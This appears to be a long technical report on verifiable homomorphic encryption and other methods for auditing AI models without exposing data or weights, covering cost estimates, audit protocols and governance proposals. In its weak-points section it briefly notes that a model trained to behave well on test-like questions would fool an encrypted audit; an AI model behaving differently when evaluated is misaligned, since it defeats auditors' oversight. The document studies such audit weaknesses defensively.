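The gap between Atapoor and colleagues' network and current language models, in orders of magnitude (factors of ten), depends on what one counts.

Llama 3.1 8B has 8 billion weights, about 26 million times as many as the small network's 303, a difference of 7.4 orders of magnitude. Kimi K2.5, a larger open model that Clarifai (2026) describes as having a trillion parameters, is 3.3 billion times the size of the small network, or 9.5 orders. The leading closed models may be larger, but their developers do not publish the figures.

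The gap is smaller when measured in multiplications, because the small network processed 4,096 sets of inputs in parallel. Its run was equivalent to about 1.3 million plain multiplications. A language model does roughly one multiplication per weight for each token, so Llama 3.1 8B needs about a trillion for a 128-token prompt. That is about 790,000 times as many, or 5.9 orders of magnitude more. The small network's proof took 167 seconds, and at that speed a proof for the prompt would take a little over four years.

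The small network and Llama also differ in depth, the number of multiplications done in sequence. The small network squares its data twice in a row and never bootstraps. Llama has 32 layers, each with several bootstrappings and the multiplications between them, for a total of hundreds of multiplications in sequence. No published proof covers even one CKKS bootstrapping, so a larger machine alone would not close this gap.

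The cost of a verified encrypted chatbot can also be estimated from the other direction, starting with a system that already runs:

1. *Plain inference.* A demonstration titled *99.5k tps on a B200* ran Llama 3.1 8B at 99,500 tokens per second on one card. That is about 10 microseconds of GPU time per token.
2. *Encryption.* Bel-0 uses eight such cards for 1.7 tokens per second, or 4.7 seconds of GPU time per token. This is about 470,000 times as much, or 5.7 orders of magnitude.
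3. *Proof, optimistic case.* If proving an encrypted computation multiplied the work by 72, as FlashProve does for plain inference, it would add 1.9 orders. Each token would then take nearly 6 minutes of GPU time.
4. *Proof, pessimistic case.* If it multiplied the work by 42,000, as in the earlier estimate for table lookups with the faster method, it would add 4.6 orders. Each token would take about 55 hours.

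A verified encrypted token would therefore take between 34 million and 20 billion times as much computation as a plain one. The overhead today is probably nearer the upper end. The lower figure uses the factor of 72, which comes from a prover that works on ordinary numbers and doesn't have to prove key switching or rescaling. The upper figure uses the factor of 42,000, which comes from measured proofs of FHE operations, although in TFHE rather than CKKS.

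Step 2 and WIRED's figure of 600 times the cost use different baselines, which is why they look inconsistent. Running 70 times slower on eight times as many cards is a factor of 560, so WIRED was probably comparing with one card that serves a single user. The 99,500 tokens represent a commercial service, which shares each card among many users. Belfort expects to share its cards too and estimates 2,800 tokens per dollar. At an assumed $5 per GPU-hour, that would be about 0.26 seconds of GPU time per token and would reduce the encryption gap from 5.7 orders of magnitude to 4.4. The company also plans models of 27 and 70 billion weights, which would need more computation per token.

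### Training

Training under encryption is further from practical than inference. If the training data are encrypted, the first update mixes them into the weights, so the weights become ciphertexts too. Every matrix product then multiplies ciphertexts by ciphertexts. The server can no longer use unencrypted weights, which are the main reason encrypted inference takes little enough computation to be practical.

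Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens. Training on a token takes roughly three times as much computation as reading it, and Fan and colleagues' system needs 2.9 seconds of GPU time to read one token. At that rate, training the 8-billion-weight model would take about four million GPU-years, not counting the extra time needed to keep the weights encrypted or to produce a proof.

Existing proofs of unencrypted training cover parts of the process. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) covers a method that adjusts a finished model by training small add-on matrices while leaving the original weights unchanged. Each step took 16.8 to 31.2 seconds to prove, so 10,000 steps would take at least 47 hours on one prover. The final proof was 4.1 MB and took 0.2 seconds to check. *zkLLMPoT* tests models of up to 13 billion weights with challenges of 512 tokens, a tiny sample of a training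 run with trillions of tokens. The proof for the largest model took 131 seconds, plus about half an hour to commit to the weights.

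## How could an outsider check an AI computation without seeing the inputs?

FHE is worth the extra computation only if the party doing the computing must not see the data. Hiding the data from the outsider who checks the work is much easier, because a zero-knowledge proof already does that.

Suppose the bank runs its own fraud detector on its own payments, and the regulator wants to know what share it flags. The bank commits to the payments and the weights, runs the detector on the unencrypted payments, and publishes the share with a zero-knowledge proof. The regulator learns the share and nothing else about the payments. Encrypting the payments would add no secrecy, since the bank already has them, and would require far more computation.

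Some checks don't need a proof either. If a model's weights are open, an auditor can download it and test it privately on secret questions, as *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) points out. If the questions can be public and only the correct answers are dangerous, as in some tests of knowledge about biological weapons, hashing is enough. *Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposes publishing each question with a hash of its correct answer. A developer then hashes its model's answer and compares the two hashes. The answers have to be hard to guess, since anyone can hash all four options of a multiple-choice question and see which one matches.

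### Four cases

| Case | Is FHE needed? | Who holds the key | Who proves | What is committed | What each side learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user checks that a provider ran the promised model | Yes, if the provider must not read the prompt | The user | The provider | The weights | User: the answer, and that the committed weights produced it. Provider: the size and time of the request |
| An auditor runs secret questions on a secret model | Yes, if the developer must not see the questions | The auditor | The developer | The weights, the questions and the correct answers | Auditor: the score. Developer: how many questions there were, and how long |
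| A regulator runs a safety classifier over many firms' logs | Only if the firms must not see the classifier | The firms and the regulator jointly | The regulator | Each firm's logs, and the classifier | Regulator: the totals. Firms: that the regulator used the committed classifier |
| Inspectors check a training run | No | Nobody | The developer | The training data and the final weights | Inspectors: whether the run met the rule. Developer: which rule they checked |

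In the user's case, the client makes all the keys and the server holds the model unencrypted. *Comparison of Fully Homomorphic Encryption and Garbled Circuit Techniques* (2025) describes this arrangement in detail. To make the answers checkable, the provider also commits to its weights and proves that each answer was computed with them. Belfort's chatbot uses the encryption but doesn't provide the proof. A user who doesn't mind the provider reading the prompt could skip encryption and ask for an ordinary zero-knowledge proof.

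In the regulator's case, the method depends on what the regulator wants to hide. Suppose five firms keep logs of conversations with their models, and a regulator wants to know how many users asked for help with a weapon. If the regulator publishes its classifier, each firm can run it on its own logs and prove that the count is correct. The firms can hide their individual counts by encrypting them and adding up the ciphertexts. This needs only a simple cipher that allows addition, and anyone can check the sum by adding the ciphertexts again.

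FHE becomes useful if the regulator wants to keep its classifier secret, for example so that firms cannot learn to reword what it would flag. The firms send encrypted logs, and the regulator runs the classifier on the ciphertexts. If the regulator held the whole key, it could decrypt the logs, so the six parties would generate the key jointly, and all six would have to take part in decryption.

The proof here protects the firms from the regulator. Without it, the regulator could replace the classifier with a function that copies out one customer's message, and the firms would help decrypt that message, believing it was a count. They should check the proof before helping with the decryption. They also have to be careful about which totals they release, because two totals together can reveal one firm's count. If the total is 41 for all five firms and 33 for the first four, the fifth firm had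 8.

In the training case, the developer already has the data and does the computing, so the inspectors need a proof but no encryption. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system, called ZkAudit. The developer commits to the training examples and the final weights, and proves that training on those examples from a random or public starting point produces those weights. An outsider can later ask any question that can be written as a program over the data and weights, such as whether the data contain a certain copyrighted work. The developer runs the program and proves the answer. The proof of training stops the developer from leaving the copyrighted work out of its commitment, because training without that work would produce different weights.

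An audit with ZkAudit could cost as little as $10 for a small recommender system and $108 for an image classifier. Proving the training step for a single image took between 47.5 and 328 seconds, depending on the numerical precision, and checking the proof took about 10 milliseconds. An alternative is multi-party computation, in which several parties compute together on data that none of them can see in full. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimate that training a network of only eight layers this way might take 5 petabytes of communication and cost $450,000 in network fees if the protocol had to withstand cheating. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes training as still substantially harder to prove than inference, because it runs for a long time, often uses randomness, and takes orders of magnitude more computation.

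### The auditor's protocol

Auditors have good reason to hide their test questions from developers, who may train on them, even by accident, and so inflate the next score. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found strong evidence of test questions leaking into training data for roughly half of the 31 models it tested. Developers, meanwhile, do not want to hand over their weights. *TRUCE* (2024) was an early paper describing both problems.

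Zero-knowledge proofs can hide a computation's inputs from the outsider checking it, but not from the party that creates the proof. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that lets a developer prove that a model with hidden weights achieved a stated score. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) calls this *verifiable testing*. South and colleagues also discuss private benchmarks, but the developer has to read the questions to create the proof, so the method could hide them only from the public.

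With verifiable FHE, the audit could work like this:

1. The developer publishes the structure of its network as a circuit, including the polynomials that replace the non-linear functions, and commits to the weights.
2. The auditor commits to the questions and the correct answers, so that it cannot change the test after seeing a result.
3. The auditor generates the keys and encrypts the questions and correct answers. It sends the ciphertexts and the evaluation key to the developer, with proofs that they are well formed and that the ciphertexts match its commitment.
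4. The developer checks these proofs and runs the network on the encrypted questions.
5. The developer marks the answers under encryption, which gives an encrypted score.
6. The developer hides any trace of the weights in the ciphertext's noise. It then proves that it did all of this correctly with the committed weights.
7. The auditor checks the proof and only then decrypts the score.
8. The auditor publishes the score with a proof of correct decryption. Anyone who has the ciphertexts and both commitments can check the whole chain.

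The marking in step 5 is simple for multiple-choice questions. Suppose the correct answers to three questions are B, C and A, and the network chooses B, D and A. Each answer is written as a list of four numbers, with a 1 for that option and 0 for the others, so B is (0, 1, 0, 0). For each question, the developer multiplies the two lists position by position, then adds up the products from all three questions. A question adds 1 to the total if the answers match and 0 otherwise, so the auditor decrypts a score of 2. The auditor doesn't learn which question the network got wrong, and the developer doesn't learn the score unless the auditor shares it.

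Finding the option the network scored highest requires comparing scores, which is awkward in CKKS. The developer could return all four scores for each question and let the auditor pick the highest, but this reveals more about the model. Written answers are harder still, because either a second model has to grade them under encryption or the auditor has to decrypt and read them.

The two sides could also swap roles. The developer would encrypt its weights, and the auditor would run its unencrypted questions on them. In the packed format described earlier, at 240 bytes per number, 8 billion encrypted weights would take about 1.9 terabytes. Encrypting the weights would also make every matrix product slower. The developer would hold the key and decrypt the result. Before handing it over, the developer would want proof that the result was a score and not a copy of some weights.

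FHE is better suited to audits than to chatbots because nobody is waiting for an audit's answers. At the speed of Fan and colleagues' encrypted Llama 3 8B, a test of 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each 128 tokens long, would take about 102 GPU-hours, which is affordable. Proving the computation would raise the total to between 305 GPU-days and nearly 500 GPU-years, given the overheads of 72 to 42,000 times assumed earlier.

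Trask and colleagues have already run this kind of audit on a commercial model, using a secure enclave instead of FHE. They tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on safety prompts that no model had ever processed, taken from the reserve set of the AILuminate benchmark. The prompts covered subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The model processed them inside an isolated H100 machine in Google's cloud, with less than 5% computing overhead. Staff of AVERI, an organisation that works on outside audits of AI, decrypted and judged the answers. A second test used prompts from Singapore's AI safety institute.

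The pilot's main bottleneck was the time people spent on legal agreements and code review, and an audit with FHE would need much of that too. But FHE would avoid one of the pilot's weaknesses. Some of Google's code for running the model was proprietary, so AVERI could not fully check that it kept the prompts inside the enclave. AVERI knowingly accepted this limitation. Google's own services also signed and verified the statement of which software was running. With FHE, Google's code would handle only ciphertexts, so the secrecy of the prompts would not depend on what that code did.

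### Weak points

A valid audit shows that the committed weights earned the score, but the developer could still give its customers a different model. The remedy, as before, is to require later proofs to use the same commitment. South and colleagues let the provider answer immediately and supply the proof later, either for every answer or only for those a customer challenges. Proving only the challenged answers takes much less computation, but each challenge covers a single answer. If the provider used a cheaper model for 5% of its answers, 100 random challenges would have a 0.6% chance of missing it, rising to 37% if it did so for 1% of answers. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) similarly recommends full proofs for audits on demand and sampling for high-volume services, but recommends enclaves instead where the parties are willing to trust the hardware.

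The audit tests a polynomial approximation of the model that customers use. The two can give different answers even though they share a commitment to the same weights, so a challenge has to tolerate some difference. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* allows for this in its definition of soundness, which accepts outputs from a distribution close to the correct model's. But a margin wide enough to allow for rounding errors may also let a slightly retrained model pass.

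The deployed product may also include a system prompt, content filters and tools, which are not in the weights. The tested program has to include them if the score is meant to describe the product.

With encryption, the developer's staff and software cannot tell test questions from ordinary ones, so they cannot single out the test questions and send them to a better model. But the network still processes the content of each question. If training has taught it to behave well on questions that look like a test, it will do so under encryption too, and the proof will still be valid.

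Encrypting the inputs makes it easier for an auditor to copy the model, because the developer cannot see what the auditor is asking. If a model multiplied its two inputs by the secret weights 3 and 5 and added the results, the input (1, 0) would return 3 and the input (0, 1) would return 5. The weights of a large network are harder to recover, but South and colleagues warn that anyone with enough outputs can train a copycat model on them.

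Releasing only the score limits this leak. A score between 0 and 1,000 contains less than 10 bits, while 8 billion weights of 16 bits each contain 128 billion bits. The parties also have to limit the number of audits, because an auditor could extract a few more bits each time by choosing new questions. The network's structure is public in any case, both here and in ZkAudit.

A single score can also hide a problem. In an example from South and colleagues, face recognition had good overall accuracy but worked much better on white and male faces. The auditor should therefore decide beforehand which groups need a separate score. Ten group scores would reveal up to ten times as much information as one, which is still very little.

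If the auditor gives its decryption key to the developer, the developer can read every question, and all the proofs remain valid. An auditor that the developer pays has some incentive to do this, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) discusses the risks of such "auditee pays" arrangements in an appendix. If the key were split between the auditor and an independent institution, both would have to collude with the developer to reveal the questions. The developer may also keep the encrypted questions for years, so a key that leaks later would expose any question the auditor still uses.

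Splitting a key among more parties creates a different problem. In the regulator's case, if decryption needs all six key holders, any firm can block a result it dislikes. If it needs only four, any four who can get the ciphertexts can secretly decrypt everyone's logs.

A developer can have many versions of its model audited and publish only the best result. Trask and colleagues cite a study in which a leading lab tested 27 private versions on a public leaderboard and then published the top scorer. Suppose 27 versions are equally good and each gets half of 1,000 questions right on average, with independent errors. The best will score about 3 percentage points above the average by luck alone. A public register of every commitment and every audit, including those with bad results, would expose this selective publication.

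The auditor can also bias the result by choosing questions that are too easy or too hard. *TRUCE* raises the related problem of how anyone can judge the quality of a secret benchmark. The auditor's commitment helps a little, because a third party can inspect the questions under a confidentiality agreement and confirm that they match the commitment.

In the regulator's case, a firm can leave its worst conversations out of the logs before committing to the logs. No proof about the remaining logs will reveal the omission, so the regulator needs a record that the firm does not control. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording fingerprints of all the traffic on the link between a data centre and the outside world. If a firm withheld a conversation, some of the recorded traffic would have no matching log.

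ZkAudit has a similar limit. It proves which data the developer used, but does not protect against training data that someone has manipulated.

### What governance proposals rely on

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes an ideal verification scheme as one that lets one party confirm that another is following agreed rules without exposing the most important secrets of either. Verifiable FHE is meant to do almost exactly this, but the main proposals for checking compliance with AI agreements rely on other methods.

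Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, called secure multi-party training and proofs of inference "nonviable" for verifying large training runs because they were too inefficient. Shavit instead proposed that AI chips save a hash of the weights in their memory at random times, while the developer keeps a transcript of the training run, with its data, settings and intermediate weights. Inspectors visit a random sample of chips, read the hashes, and ask for the transcripts that explain them. They then repeat short stretches of the training on a small offline computer cluster that both sides trust, and check that the results roughly match the transcript.

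Shavit estimates that monitoring 10 million chips worldwide for training runs of around 10²⁵ operations would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The transcript check is the weakest part of the proposal because researchers have found ways to forge transcripts that pass existing versions.

Later proposals also rejected cryptographic proofs. Ammann and Dalrymple, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, accept that zero-knowledge proofs could in theory verify some claims, but call the proofs "egregiously expensive" for AI and favour special hardware. In April 2026, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* proposed enclaves and said proofs would take too much computation for models with tens of billions of weights.

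That judgement is out of date for unencrypted inference. In 2024, South and colleagues needed 46 minutes to prove one inference by a model with 250,000 weights. Sable and FlashProve now handle models as large as those described as out of reach in the grant proposal.

Checking only random samples would reduce the work further. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes a system for rival states in which devices on the network cables record hashes of all traffic. The monitored country keeps the data, and the other side picks random samples to be checked. Plan A is to repeat the sampled computations in an isolated room inside the data centre, on machines from at least three different sources. Plan B is to use zero-knowledge proofs, "if and when they mature".

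Cankaya wants the whole system to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. If inspectors asked for a proof of one inference in 10,000, FlashProve's overhead of up to 94 times would add just under 1% to the computing work. At the same sampling rate, verifiable FHE, which takes at least 34 million times the work of plain inference, would multiply the total by at least 3,400. Verifiable FHE and proofs of large training runs are therefore still too expensive, but sampled proofs of ordinary inference no longer are.

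Cankaya also objects that confidential data must not leave the monitored site, "not even in encrypted form", and more efficient FHE would not remove this objection. The rule excludes the regulator's case, where firms send encrypted logs to someone else's server. A rival state could store the ciphertexts and read them years later if it obtained the key or broke the cipher. The rule does not exclude the auditor's case, because encrypted questions go into the site and only a score comes out.

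Hardware-based methods are difficult to use between rival states because neither side trusts the other's chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers running both the tests and the deployed model in enclaves and checking that the weights match. It describes the methods for this as "nearly solved in theory" for basic evaluations, but warns that existing hardware may not be secure enough. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also sees severe security challenges in relying on features built into AI chips, including suppliers that the other side does not trust. Cryptographic proofs would be most valuable here, because their soundness does not depend on who made the prover's chips.

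Similar limits apply to audits within one country. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines several levels of assurance. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the highest level includes inspections at short notice, hardware attestation, destructive testing of sample chips and continuous monitoring for deception. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes the highest levels as "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

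Proofs of any kind also cover only part of what an agreement has to verify. Baker and colleagues divide the task into checking the computing that a country declares and finding any that it doesn't. A proof can show that a declared model came from the declared data or passed a test, but it cannot reveal a hidden data centre. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. Three of them could provide some assurance with relatively little preparation: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence work. The other three still need substantial research before they would be hard to evade: security features in chips, devices that monitor network traffic, and sensors that measure things like power use.

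## When would another method do the job better?

Verifiable FHE multiplies the work of running a language model by at least 34 million, according to the earlier estimates. Other methods let a server compute on private data with far less computation, but their users have to trust chip makers, data-centre staff or a group of companies. To compare the methods, this section asks of each one whom the user must trust, who sees the data, who can check the result, how much computation it needs and how it fails.

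### Secure enclaves

An enclave processes plain data in a protected part of the processor that even the machine's owner cannot read. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory with keys that the operating system never holds. If the bank used an enclave for its fraud detector, it would proceed as follows:

1. The processor hashes the software as it loads and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer has certified. The graphics card adds a signed report of its own.
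2. The bank checks the signatures and compares the hash with that of a program it has inspected.
3. The bank sends its payments, encrypted so that only this enclave can read them.
4. The enclave decrypts the payments, runs the detector and returns encrypted scores.

The signed statement is called an *attestation*. A regulator can also check it without seeing any payments. It shows only which program the processor loaded, so a bug in that program could still leak the payments or produce wrong scores.

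Enclaves add little computation. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same models with and without protection on a machine with eight B200 cards. With protection, a well-configured system lost 1 to 3% of its speed when running a model and 10 to 13% when training one. A poorly configured system could lose 30 to 40%, mainly because each command to the graphics card takes at least 12 microseconds longer under encryption. A test program that sent about 181 commands per step ran 2.4 times slower with protection, but bundling the commands into one reduced the slowdown to 4%. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai and did not test whether the protection holds, but other speed measurements are similar. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) found a loss of 4 to 8% on the older H100. By comparison, Belfort's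 encrypted chatbot runs about 70 times slower than the plain model.

Customers can already rent such systems. Azure, Google Cloud and AWS were all promoting confidential computing for AI by 2024, and Google announced protected clusters with H100 cards in May 2025, according to a timeline by Unmitigated Risk.

The weak point is the attestation signing key. For years, researchers stole secrets from enclaves by running software on the same processor and observing effects such as timing. Three attacks in 2025 used hardware instead. Battering RAM and WireTap worked only on machines with older DDR4 memory, but *TEE.fail* works on current DDR5 servers. SecurityWeek attributes it to researchers at Purdue University and Georgia Tech, who placed a device between the processor and its memory to record the encrypted traffic. The device costs less than $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025). Intel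 and AMD encrypt memory deterministically, so repeated data can produce repeated ciphertexts. The researchers used this to recover keys, including attestation keys from fully updated machines.

With such a key, an attacker can run an AI model outside any enclave and still pass Nvidia's checks. The bank would see a valid attestation and send its payments to an unprotected machine, losing both secrecy and correctness without warning.

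The attacker needs physical access to a server and control of its operating system kernel (Schneier, 2025, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*). An outside hacker rarely has both, but the cloud company does, and the enclave is supposed to keep that company out. SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD plans a fix. Both companies regard physical attacks as outside what these products are meant to resist. A bank that trusts a large provider's guards and staff might accept that risk, but a rival state could not.

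### Encryption for secrecy, an enclave for correctness

The bank could also keep its payments encrypted and use an enclave only to establish which program ran. *Teaching an Old Dog New Tricks* presents Argos, a system that does this. Its processor handles only ciphertexts, so it holds no secrets that spying software on the same machine could steal. The one remaining secret is the signing key, which Argos keeps in a trusted platform module (TPM), a separate security chip found in many computers.

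A monitor program of about 18,000 lines isolates the FHE computation from the rest of the machine and keeps a running hash of the program, inputs and outputs. At the end, the TPM signs the hash. Signing takes about 0.2 seconds because the TPM is slow, but one signature can cover a batch of computations.

On a 2017 desktop computer, Argos made three small FHE computations about 3% slower on average. The largest took 4.45 milliseconds instead of 4.38. When Viand and colleagues proved the same computation with Groth16, the proof took 634 seconds, about 45,000 times as long as their own run without a proof. Argos can also include the server's private data in the signed hash. With a database of about a million records, hashing took half a second and each private lookup took 1% longer. These tests all ran on an ordinary processor. The encrypted language models described earlier need graphics cards,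 so Argos's design would have to cover those before it could be used for such models.

If someone forges the TPM's signature, finds a bug in the monitor or interferes with the hardware, the bank can receive false scores. But its payments stay encrypted, so the cloud company would still need something like a reaction attack to read them. That makes Argos safer than an ordinary enclave for data that must stay secret for a long time, although its 3% overhead comes on top of the full overhead of FHE.

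### Repeating the computation

A second server can check an FHE computation by repeating it, because this doesn't require the secret key. If the two servers publish hashes of their results and the hashes differ, at least one result is wrong.

Zama uses this method to support encrypted values on public blockchains, which are shared ledgers maintained by many computers. When a program on the blockchain adds two encrypted balances, the blockchain records only the instruction. Separate servers called *coprocessors* each do the addition with TFHE and sign a hash of the result, and the system accepts the result most of them agree on. Zama names five operators at launch, including itself, though the same document elsewhere mentions three. According to Zama's *Coprocessor*, results are valid as long as more than half of the coprocessors are honest. Operators deposit tokens that they can lose if they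 are caught cheating.

Five servers do five times the work of one, which is still tiny next to the work of producing a proof. Zama estimates that a coprocessor costs $15,000 a month for every 10 transactions per second. At full load, that rate gives about 26 million transactions a month, so five coprocessors cost about 0.3 cents per transaction. Zama would like to let anyone compute results and attach a proof, but says that proofs on top of FHE are still impractical. OpenZeppelin (2025) agreed when it compared proofs with deposits and penalties.

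With five coprocessors, any three could collude to approve a false result. Outsiders could expose them by repeating the computation, but perhaps too late. Coprocessors also report who may decrypt which value, so a dishonest majority might get someone's balance decrypted, and penalizing them afterward would not make it secret again. The same concern applies to Fhenix's *FHE-Rollups* (2023). It proposes an *optimistic* design, in which a result stands unless someone challenges it in time, to avoid having every node repeat the work.

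If a computation uses secret inputs, such as the cloud company's weights, nobody else can repeat it. Zama avoids this problem by encrypting everyone's data under one shared public key. The cloud company could encrypt its weights the same way, but the server would then have to multiply ciphertexts by ciphertexts throughout.

#### When honest servers disagree

The floating-point transforms in TFHE libraries can round differently on different processors, so honest servers may produce different hashes. In an example from Walllnut's *FHE16*, two generations of Intel server chip added the same encryptions of 123 and 456 and produced different ciphertexts. Walllnut develops a rival library that uses only whole numbers.

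In the toy scheme, (51, 219) and (51, 220) both decrypt to 1, but their hashes are unrelated. A checker cannot solve this by accepting small differences between ciphertexts, because bootstrapping can make them large. It splits numbers into digits and multiplies each digit by a random-looking piece of the key, so changing one digit by 1 can make two ciphertexts look unrelated even though they contain the same message.

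Even on a single machine, the same random seed can give different bootstrapping keys. The developer furkanturan reported this in *Have a method to select deterministic FFT algorithms for all supported PolynomialSize*, after testing Belfort's hardware accelerator. It happened in about 1 run in 10 on some Intel processors and 1 in 10,000 on AMD ones. Zama's library timed several versions of the fast Fourier transform at start-up and chose between them, so the choice could vary from run to run. Always using the same version solved the problem, and Zama's *tfhe 1.6.1* includes an example of how to do this. But according to Walllnut, Zama's graphics-card code uses a different algorithm and produces incompatible ciphertexts. Coprocessors that move to graphics cards, as Zama planned for the end of 2026, would therefore have to switch together.

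Security can also require the server to add randomness as it computes, which would make honest results differ. *Reactive Correctness, sINDCPA-D-Security and Deterministic Evaluation for TFHE* (Smart and Walter, 2025) shows that this randomness is needed to achieve both IND-CPA-D and a stronger version of it. The paper then shows how to make TFHE evaluation deterministic again while keeping the stronger security, if one treats a hash function as perfectly random.

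Unencrypted AI models have a similar problem. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that common software for running them gives repeatable results under fixed conditions, but the results vary when the conditions change. So an inspector can reproduce an answer exactly, but only if they know the conditions under which the model ran.

#### Spot checks

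A checker can save work by repeating only a random sample. Suppose a server falsifies 1% of its tasks. Each random check then has a 99% chance of finding nothing wrong, and the chance that 300 checks all find nothing is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

The checker therefore has about a 95% chance of catching the server at least once. To have the same chance of catching a server that falsifies only 0.1% of its tasks, the checker needs about 3,000 checks. The number of checks needed barely depends on the total number of tasks, so 300 checks work about as well for 30 million tasks as for 30,000. The server has to publish hashes of all its results before it learns which ones the checker will choose. Otherwise, it could falsify only results that won't be checked.

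Spot checks are effective against cheating that must be repeated many times. The CKKS attack described earlier needed 1,801 false results to recover a sparse key. If the bank had 1% of results checked before using them and stopped at the first false one, the chance of missing all 1,801 would be about 1 in 70 million, although the server might learn part of the key before it was caught. But a single false result that copies out one customer's payment would go undetected 99% of the time.

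Penalties can make up for some of this. If a false result gains the server $100 and the bank checks 1% of results, a fine of more than $10,000 makes cheating unprofitable on average. Setting the right fine is much harder when cheating gains the server a secret whose value to the server is unknown.

### Splitting the data among several servers

Both Argos and repeated computation leave someone holding the decryption key. Multi-party computation (MPC) avoids this through *secret sharing*, which gives each server only a piece of the data. To split the number 5 between two servers, the bank could give 9 to one and 13 to the other, since 9 + 13 = 22, which is 5 modulo 17. If the bank picks the 9 at random, neither piece alone reveals anything about the 5. To add two shared numbers, each server adds the two pieces it holds.

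Multiplication requires messages. Suppose the servers want to multiply a shared x = 5 by a shared y = 4. Beforehand, they obtain shares of two random numbers, a = 3 and b = 6, and of the product ab, which is 1 modulo 17. They reveal x − a = 2 and y − b = 15 to each other, which tells them nothing about x and y because a and b are random and secret. They then use the identity

xy = (x − a)(y − b) + (x − a)·b + (y − b)·a + ab

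Each server can, on its own, compute its share of the right side. The total is 13 + 12 + 11 + 1 = 37, which is 3 modulo 17. This is correct, because 5·4 = 20 is also 3 modulo 17.

The arithmetic is nearly as fast as on plain data, so the overhead comes mostly from the network. Servers can reduce the traffic for matrix products by masking whole matrices at once, but comparisons and other non-linear steps take many rounds of messages. If a language model needed 1,000 rounds per token and each round took 20 milliseconds, the servers would spend 20 seconds per token waiting for messages, however fast their processors were. For training, the traffic can reach petabytes.

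In the simplest version, a server can change the answer by changing its piece. Stronger versions attach a tag to every number. The tag of x is α·x, where α is a secret number that no server knows. Both α and the tags are split into pieces among the servers. If α is 7, the tag of 5 is 35, or 1 modulo 17. A server that changes the 5 to a 6 must also raise the tag by 7, and it can only guess that amount. With a large prime in place of 17, it would almost certainly guess wrong, and the other servers would stop the computation.

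Protection against cheating can add fairly little overhead for specialised tasks. *Teaching an Old Dog New Tricks* cites a protocol for finding the entries that two private lists share, in which this protection added 19% to the running time and 67% to the traffic.

With tags, one honest server is enough to protect both the data and the answer. The bank and the cloud company could each run a server, and neither would have to trust anyone else. They would have to stay online and exchange messages throughout, whereas with FHE the bank sends one ciphertext and waits. A regulator could run a third server, but a regulator that only checked the result afterwards would have to trust that the servers had not colluded. If all the servers pool their pieces, they can read everything and leave no evidence.

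Zama uses MPC only to generate its shared key and to decrypt results, so the parties exchange few messages. Thirteen organisations hold pieces of the key, and decryption gives the correct result even if up to a third of them (four) misbehave. The other nine must therefore be able to decrypt on their own, so any nine that colluded could read everyone's data. To make this harder, Zama requires each organisation to keep its piece in an AWS enclave. Zama says that extracting the pieces would then require AWS and several of the organisations to collude. Zama rates enclaves as insecure in its own comparison of methods, but here it uses them only as a second barrier.

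### A program that holds the key

*Obfuscation* would remove the need for key holders. It turns a program into a form that anyone can run but nobody can understand. One could put the decryption key inside an obfuscated program that takes an encrypted result and a proof, and decrypts the result only if the proof is valid. Whoever created the program would have to destroy their copy of the key or create the program jointly with others.

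Researchers showed in 2001 that perfect obfuscation, which reveals nothing except a program's outputs, is impossible in general. They now aim for *indistinguishability obfuscation* (iO), which guarantees that nobody can tell apart the obfuscated forms of two programs that do the same thing. In *Obfuscation* (2026), Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin describes constructions that rest on reasonable assumptions but whose running time grows faster than λ¹⁰, where λ is the security level, usually 100 or more. That is at least 10²⁰ steps before counting the program's size, and Buterin says running one would take longer than the lifetime of the universe.

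*Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025) uses matrix products to replace one of the slowest parts of obfuscation, an encryption repeated for every bit of input. The method runs the computation under FHE and builds the check into the decryption step, which works only on the output of the agreed circuit. Buterin's *Obfuscation (Part II)* calls the running time "planetary" instead of galactic, which is still infeasible, and warns that the method relies on much less tested assumptions.

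The project still has far to go. PSE's *Machina iO* puts its 2026 roadmap at 10% complete. The goal is to obfuscate a program that takes 64 bits of input, or eight characters of text, whereas a 200 kB proof, like the one for a TFHE bootstrapping, has 1.6 million bits. The team planned to start work on checking proofs inside an obfuscated program only in the last quarter of the year.

Even a fast version could not limit the number of audits. Anyone can copy an obfuscated program and run each copy from the start, so the program cannot count how many results it has released. Buterin suggests using a blockchain to keep this kind of record.

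### Choosing a method

| Method | Whom must one trust? | Who sees the data? | Who can check the result? | Cost | How does it fail? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiable FHE | The key holder and the cryptography | The key holder | Anyone, if the proof is public | At least 34 million times plain inference | Broken cryptography could expose data or allow false proofs |
| Secure enclave | The chip makers, the software and anyone with physical access | Nobody outside the enclave | Anyone who accepts the chip makers' signatures | 1–3% for inference, 10–13% for training, if well configured | A stolen key exposes data and allows false results, without warning |
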